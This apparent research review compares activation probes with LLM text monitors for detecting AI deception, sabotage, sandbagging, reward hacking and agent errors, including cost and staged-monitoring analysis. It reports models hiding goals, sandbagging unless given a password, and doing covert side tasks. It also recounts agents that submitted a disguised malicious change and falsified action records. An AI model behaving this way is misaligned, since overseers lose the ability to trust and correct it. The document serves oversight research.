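This test suits methods that read the transcript, because every claim can be checked against the conversation. A second test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. A linear probe found that information in the activations, but monitors that read the verbal accounts recovered little of it. A white-box method can therefore do poorly even when the activations contain the information.

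### FAR.AI's case for probes

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for white-box methods in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A black-box monitor has to be trustworthy and capable enough to understand the model it checks, and developers may struggle to find one that is both. A probe avoids this problem because it uses what the monitored model has already computed. FAR.AI also argues that a model has to avoid contradicting itself across many situations to deceive people strategically, so it needs a consistent internal representation of the truth, which a probe could detect.

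FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having such a goal. The denials contain no evidence of the goal, but a black-box monitor that collected enough of the physics answers could notice the pattern.

The argument applies less clearly to honest mistakes. An agent that never checked a car's year doesn't know the true year, so a probe has no hidden knowledge to find. FAR.AI also concedes that a probe can lose information when it decodes activations, and that probes may transfer to new situations less well than language models with broad knowledge. In March 2026, its future work still included showing that white-box methods do at least as well as black-box ones in typical cases.

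Its researchers published such a test in October, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement the assistant had reason to know was false. Their most flexible probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens. They then gave agents ordinary tasks and, in some runs, also told them to do a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

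In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. This means that when a sabotage case was paired with a harmless one, the probe ranked them in the wrong order 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the text monitor. In BashArena, where agents work through a command line, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.980 for the probe and 0.976 for the text monitor.

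The text monitors were strong models, including Kimi K3, a large model with downloadable weights, and the agent's own model. Some commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, refused too many requests to be included. The monitors received only the agent's actions and their results, without its chain of thought or system prompt. The researchers withheld these because they expect future models' reasoning to become harder to monitor. Their result therefore doesn't show that a probe beats a monitor that also reads the chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, reading it made monitors far more effective.

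The agents in these tests were following instructions to misbehave, so the result concerns deliberate misconduct. In the training data, however, a statement was labeled knowingly false if it contradicted clear evidence in the text, such as a tool result. By that rule, the used-car agent's "2022" would count even if the agent had overlooked the year. It is an open question whether the probe would flag that kind of mistake in a real run.

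Another of their tests closely resembles the example of the two kinds of used-car agent. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A monitor that reads only the denial can't tell the lies from the honest denials, though one that could study each model's other behaviour might.

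### Probes that read the text

A probe can also succeed because the text reveals the behaviour and the activations reflect the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this on probes for sandbagging, bias, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the system prompt or statements in the chain of thought, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

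They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it:

| Behaviour | AUROC with the text unfiltered | AUROC on models that never mention the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The probe became almost useless for detecting sandbagging, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from evidence a text monitor could also have used. But the comparison has two weaknesses. Filtering out a token removes its activations as well as its text, and the model may represent the behaviour most strongly in those activations. The specially trained models may also represent the behaviour differently from models that follow an instruction.

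These figures have no text monitor's score for comparison, so they can't show which method is better. They do show that a high probe score alone is weak evidence of an advantage over reading the text. The comparison with a word-count classifier on mathematics had the same problem. The identical denials in *Telling FIBS* are stronger evidence because a monitor reading only the text couldn't tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data and more flexible probes than most earlier work, which may be why their probes succeeded on a hidden-goal test where an earlier study's probes had failed.

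### A contest between lie detectors

An operator who already has a text monitor may care less about which method wins than about what a probe would add. Parrack and colleagues (2025) measure this directly:

boost = score with the probe − score without the probe.

A probe that does worse than the text monitor can still improve detection if it catches different cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues count that study among those in which probes did at least as well as black-box monitors, but describe the overall evidence as mixed.

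A contest in July 2026 allows a similar comparison. Nineteen teams built detectors for lies by models with 27 to 120 billion weights. The black-box detectors could question the suspect model and use a judge with only 9 billion weights, so the judge was weak. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes how one of the leading teams went about it. Its judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. The table shows average AUROCs over three model families on the contest's two validation sets:

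| Detector | Easier set | Harder set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' LLM judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best activation probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's black-box detector | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box detector | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

White-box access raised the score by 0.019, and some of that gain may not have come from activations. The white-box detector used the same judge as the black-box one and added the suspect's token probabilities when the suspect was asked whether its own reply was honest. It used a probe only in runs with tool calls where the judge had found no claims to check. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap. Its white-box detector scored about 0.97 and its black-box detector about 0.95.

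In response to the case for probes, EleutherAI argues that a judge can use its own knowledge and the context of the run. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario, but each of the five linear probes the team tested scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The team suggests using several narrow probes instead of one general lie detector.

The contest also favoured judges, because many of the lies were about facts that a judge could check. EleutherAI acknowledges that a judge weaker than the suspect may struggle with lies that depend on how the suspect weighed the evidence. The team also tried hundreds of detector variants while the scores were public, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Fact-checking can catch mistakes as well as lies, but only if the judge has the correct answer. A judge couldn't tell what year a particular car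 was built, for example, unless the log contained it.

### Audits of whole models

Some audits test whether a model has a hidden problem at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in which a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed below their ability unless they received a password, and three were harmless but had features that might look suspicious. One sandbagger, Cedar, counted 8 musical instruments in a list but gave the right answer, 11, when it received the password.

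A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts with help from language-model agents, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

The blue team relied mostly on black-box methods. Its probes had given Cedar higher deception scores across many tasks. Later analysis confirmed that these scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after allowing for wrong answers. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless quirks and failed on the other sandbagger, and the team had no good way to tell which probe results to believe.

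In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on one correct example raised Cedar's performance so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. On the black-box side, experts made a serious effort to find deliberate underperformance in models trained to avoid detection. The exercise mainly shows that an accurate probe is of little use if nobody can confirm its accuracy. Five models are too few to estimate how often either method would succeed.

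Black-box tools did better than white-box tools in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). The benchmark has 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that they don't readily disclose. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One white-box tool, which steered the models towards honesty, lowered it to 22.3%.

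Another language model helped those black-box tools by writing many varied prompts for the model being investigated. Without that help, they reached only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. The tools that read activations used 50 fixed, general prompts, so part of the gap may come from better prompts rather than from the choice to read outputs. The benchmark also appeared before natural language autoencoders, which helped an auditing agent in Anthropic's later test.

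White-box tools can also make one planted problem easier to detect and another harder. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had trained into medical models. All three white-box tools improved its results for racial bias, but steering lowered its success at finding age bias by 21 percentage points. Black-box success correlated strongly with how often a model's outputs stated its bias (0.79).

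### Ordinary agent errors

No published study appears to have tested a probe and a strong LLM judge on the same ordinary agent errors. The closest is the customer-service test by Naagarajan and Streif described earlier, in which the activation detector scored 0.79. Their detector needed no examples of failure. For each step, it measured how far the activations were from those in known successful runs:

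distance = ‖(*h* − *μ*) / *σ*‖ / √*d*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and the typical spread of each entry in the successful runs, and *d* is the number of entries. The largest distance at any step became the score for the run.

The LLM judge that Naagarajan and Streif used for comparison, Mistral-Small-24B, was fairly small and worked from a single prompt with no examples. It classified 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking runs by the probability of failure it assigned gave an AUROC of 0.43, no better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif don't treat this as the best a judge could do. The judge couldn't inspect the final state of the database, which determined success, and some successful runs ended with the same polite handover to a person as the failures.

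They also tested a detector that measured how far a run's text was from the text of successful runs. It scored 0.55. On a smaller set of runs it had scored 0.81, but changing only the language model that played the customer lowered its score to 0.55 too. The activation detector's score stayed at about 0.8. An evaluation with simulated customers can therefore make a text monitor look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the agent.

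The most relevant result for implicit errors comes from runs in which no tool returned an error, where the activation detector scored 0.62 and the text detector 0.58. With 73 failures and 62 successes, that gap is too small to show which detector is better. The agent was also weak, succeeding in only 64 of the 660 runs, so the results may not apply to current agents.

Text monitors often get less preparation than probes in such comparisons. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether a probe could detect when an agent was about to reveal a secret at another agent's request. The researchers list as a limitation that they trained the probe but did not tune their main text monitor's prompt.

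Other work on ordinary errors tests only one of the two methods. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests probes trained to detect wrong tool calls, including calls with a plausible but incorrect value. Across 18 models, most probes scored above 0.80, and many scored above 0.75 on kinds of error absent from their training data. A measure based on token probabilities averaged 0.62 for models with about 8 billion weights and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. A used-car agent might make honest errors of this kind, but each test involved a single request, and the paper did not test an LLM judge.

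Rahman and colleagues tested strong judges, but no probes, on long agent runs. Of six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A probe could improve greatly on these results, but the probes used to locate faulty steps in mathematics did no better than a rule based on length.

As with the mathematics probes, differences in task difficulty can make a detector look better than it is. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same agent. Early in a run, behaviour-based predictors, published monitors and activation probes all had an AUROC between about 0.50 and 0.55. The signal grew stronger later in the run and was clearer for weaker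 agents. The main tests of behaviour and of activations used different collections of runs, so this isn't a direct comparison either. But with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, well above what either method reached early in a run.

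## What does each method cost, and how are they combined?

Stopping a failing run early saves money only if the monitor is cheap. A linear probe adds almost no computation while the agent is running. The activation vectors of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so a probe needs about 7,000 additions and multiplications per token, while the model needs about 15 billion, or roughly two per weight. A separate LLM monitor can't reuse the model's computation and has to process the whole text itself. If it is about as capable as the agent's model, it may double the computation for the run.

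### Access and upkeep

The probe takes this little compute only if the activations are already available. At two bytes per entry, the activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B take up about 7 gigabytes for a run of a million tokens, while the text takes up about 4 megabytes. Most operators will therefore want to calculate the probe's score during the run and discard the activations. If they later train a better probe, they have to feed the old transcripts back through the model, which takes about as much compute as having an LLM of the same size read them.

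A probe also needs labelled examples, though these can be fairly simple. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. The company's researchers found it from short artificial code examples by subtracting one average from another:

*w* = (average *h* in examples with cheating) − (average *h* in examples without it).

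Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. The mathematics probes described earlier transferred much worse. Cheating may be easier for probes to detect because it tends to involve the same few concepts, such as gaming a metric or avoiding detection. By contrast, an agent that overlooks a car's year and one that misreads a refund policy may have nothing similar in their activations.

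Each new model needs a new probe, since the numbers in *w* are meaningless in a network with different weights. This needn't take much work, because the operator can often reuse the labelled transcripts by running them through the new model. But those transcripts contain the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

An LLM monitor works on any transcript, including one from a model that the operator can't access. Its price depends on the amount of text and on how often the monitor reads it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the log. One reading at the end covers 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole log after every step covers

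1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

Software can save some of this work by storing computations for text that hasn't changed. If the monitor must approve each action, the agent still has to wait for its verdict, whereas a probe's score for a token is ready as soon as the model has processed that token. Goodfire suggests using probe scores to pause a run while the agent is still cheating, or to find broken tasks that encourage cheating.

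LLM monitors need upkeep too. Changing the monitor can change the error rates, and some models refuse the task. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as monitors, but both refused to label the logs. A different prompt would probably have worked, but the results would not have been comparable with METR's earlier ones.

### The bill for 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face break-in, is the best-documented case of what reading on a large scale costs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. They used an estimated $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised their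 limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

That is about $300 per transcript. Hall and Thompson say the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million and the model cost $2 per million tokens (both figures are assumptions), reading each transcript once would have cost about $4, or about $5,200 in total. The rest presumably went on the messages, experiments, and rereading the transcripts with new questions. An investigation needs this extra work because nobody knows at the start what to look for. A monitor that checks each run for a known kind of fault can cost far less.

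Even reading each transcript only once becomes expensive with enough runs. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation involving 481 million transcripts and calls using LLM judges at that scale "prohibitively expensive". Whether that is right depends heavily on how long the transcripts are. At the same assumed price, reading them all would cost about $1.9 million if they averaged 2,000 tokens, and $1.9 billion if they averaged 2 million.

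METR also didn't get a dependable analysis for the money. The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and the researchers could check only part of them.

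GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but can't rule them out. The evidence was not fully reliable either. METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified some records of their actions in over 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But it also thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

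### When faulty runs are rare

Checking false alarms can take more work than running the monitor. In the earlier sandbagging example, one run in a hundred was faulty. Suppose instead that only one in a thousand is. In a million runs, the same monitor, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would flag 800 of the 1,000 faulty runs and 49,950 of the sound ones, so only 1.6% of its flags would be correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking all of them would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

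In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are faulty, then

share of flags that are correct = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. In this example, perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.6% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. Confirming such a low rate would take a test with several thousand sound runs, and many of the studies described earlier had fewer than a hundred sound runs.

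Tests with many faulty runs can make a monitor's flags look more reliable than they will be in use. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three of the most capable open models on three agent benchmarks. Its definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. If a probe has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, 95% of its flags are correct when half of all runs are faulty, but only 1.9% are correct when one run in a thousand is faulty.

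### A probe before an LLM reader

A staged system reduces both the reading and the false alarms. The probe scores every run, and the LLM reads only the runs that the probe flags. Suppose the probe has the rates just given and the LLM reader has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. For the same million runs:

| System | Runs the LLM reads | Faulty runs found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
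|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| LLM reader alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Probe, then LLM reader | 50,900 | 855 | about 500 | 63% |

The staged system sends about 5% of the runs to the LLM reader, so at $4 per reading, the cost falls from $4 million to about $204,000. It also raises about a twentieth as many false alarms as the LLM reader alone. But it finds 45 fewer faulty runs, because the LLM never reads the ones that the probe misses. The operator could use some of the savings to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more LLM readings, so that fewer faulty runs are missed.

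The operator could instead spend the savings on a stronger model to read the remaining runs. A cheaper model with 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would find 665 faulty runs and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so only 21% of its flags would be correct. With so few runs left to read, a stronger model is probably worth its price, particularly if people have to check every flag.

### Shared mistakes

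The figures for the staged system assume that the two monitors make independent mistakes. Under this assumption, the reader is no more likely to flag a sound run if the probe has flagged it, and no more likely to miss a faulty run if the probe has missed it. The assumption may well be false, since an odd but harmless run can trigger both monitors.

If their mistakes instead overlap as much as possible, the reader misses 100 faulty runs, including all 50 that the probe misses, so the system finds 900. This is more than before, because the reader would have missed the probe's 50 anyway. But the probe now passes on to the reader all 9,990 sound runs that the reader wrongly flags. The system raises 9,990 false alarms instead of 500, and only 8.3% of its flags are correct, the same as with the reader alone, though it still saves 95% of the reading.

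Shared misses are more harmful if the operator flags a run whenever either monitor flags it. If the monitors' mistakes were independent, the combined system would miss only 5 of the 1,000 faulty runs. If the reader misses everything that the probe misses, the system misses 50, and adding the reader catches no additional faulty runs.

A staged system also finds fewer faulty runs than expected when the tests left out a kind of error that neither monitor can detect. For example, 300 of the 1,000 faulty runs might involve the silent API failures described earlier, which neither the log nor the activations would reveal. If both monitors miss all 300 and perform as expected on the rest, the system finds about 600 faulty runs, not 855. The operator can't tell this from the flags, because fewer flags could equally mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes.

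Two readers based on the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it in harmless-sounding terms. The first analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the write-up may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents had approved the change. A probe at least uses different evidence, and adding one improved detection in some of the earlier experiments, though often only slightly.

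### Staged systems in use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described probe-first systems in early 2026. These are designed to detect users trying to misuse a model, not agents' mistakes. Anthropic's is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. About 5.5% of exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with the verdict of a separate language model.

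The whole system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reach the second stage and about 50 are refused. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing power that Anthropic's researchers needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange. Combining the probe and the language model also let fewer attacks through than using either alone, which the researchers attribute to the two making partly different mistakes.

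Google DeepMind's researchers looked for requests for help with cyberattacks and ran into a problem that matters for agents too. A probe that averages its scores over a whole text can lose a short warning sign in a long one. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and all the others score 0:

| Length of the text | Average over all tokens | Highest average over ten consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.5 | 5 |
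| 10,000 tokens | 0.005 | 5 |

In their tests, a simple averaging probe trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones. Their best design, which takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and then uses the highest result, missed 3%. It was trained without long texts, and including them would have made training 22 times as expensive. Detecting one bad step in a long agent run presents the same difficulty. But a long run also has more windows, so a harmless one is more likely to get a high score by accident.

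The probes were at least as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap language model prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. When the probe handled most of the traffic and passed 8% to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone. That is better than in the worked example, where the staged system raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more of the cases it was meant to catch.

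Both systems show that it is practical for developers to screen everything with a probe, at least for misuse. A request for help with a weapon appears in the text, where any monitor can find it, and developers can write thousands of examples to train on. Implicit errors are a different problem because the monitor has to detect something the agent didn't do, as when a used-car agent forgets to set the year, and the next agent will forget something else.

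OpenAI uses the same order for its own agents. A further automated investigation follows the probes, the reviewing model and the investigating agent mentioned at the start. People respond to the findings, ideally before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitoring.

Recorded incidents make realistic tests, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. The same weakness affects an earlier OpenAI result, in which a monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported independently, plus some things they hadn't. Employees are more likely to report a deleted folder than a plausible wrong number in a spreadsheet. A monitor could therefore do very well on reported cases and still miss most of the failures that nobody notices.

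Auditing ordinary traffic avoids this bias, provided the audit includes runs that no monitor flagged, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In the worked example, about 949,000 unflagged runs contain 50 faulty ones, so a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain one or none. If the probe were much worse than the operator believed and missed half of all faulty runs, the sample would contain about five. In both cases, the LLM reader would also wrongly flag around 100 sound runs in the sample, and somebody would have to review all the flagged runs to tell the two cases apart.
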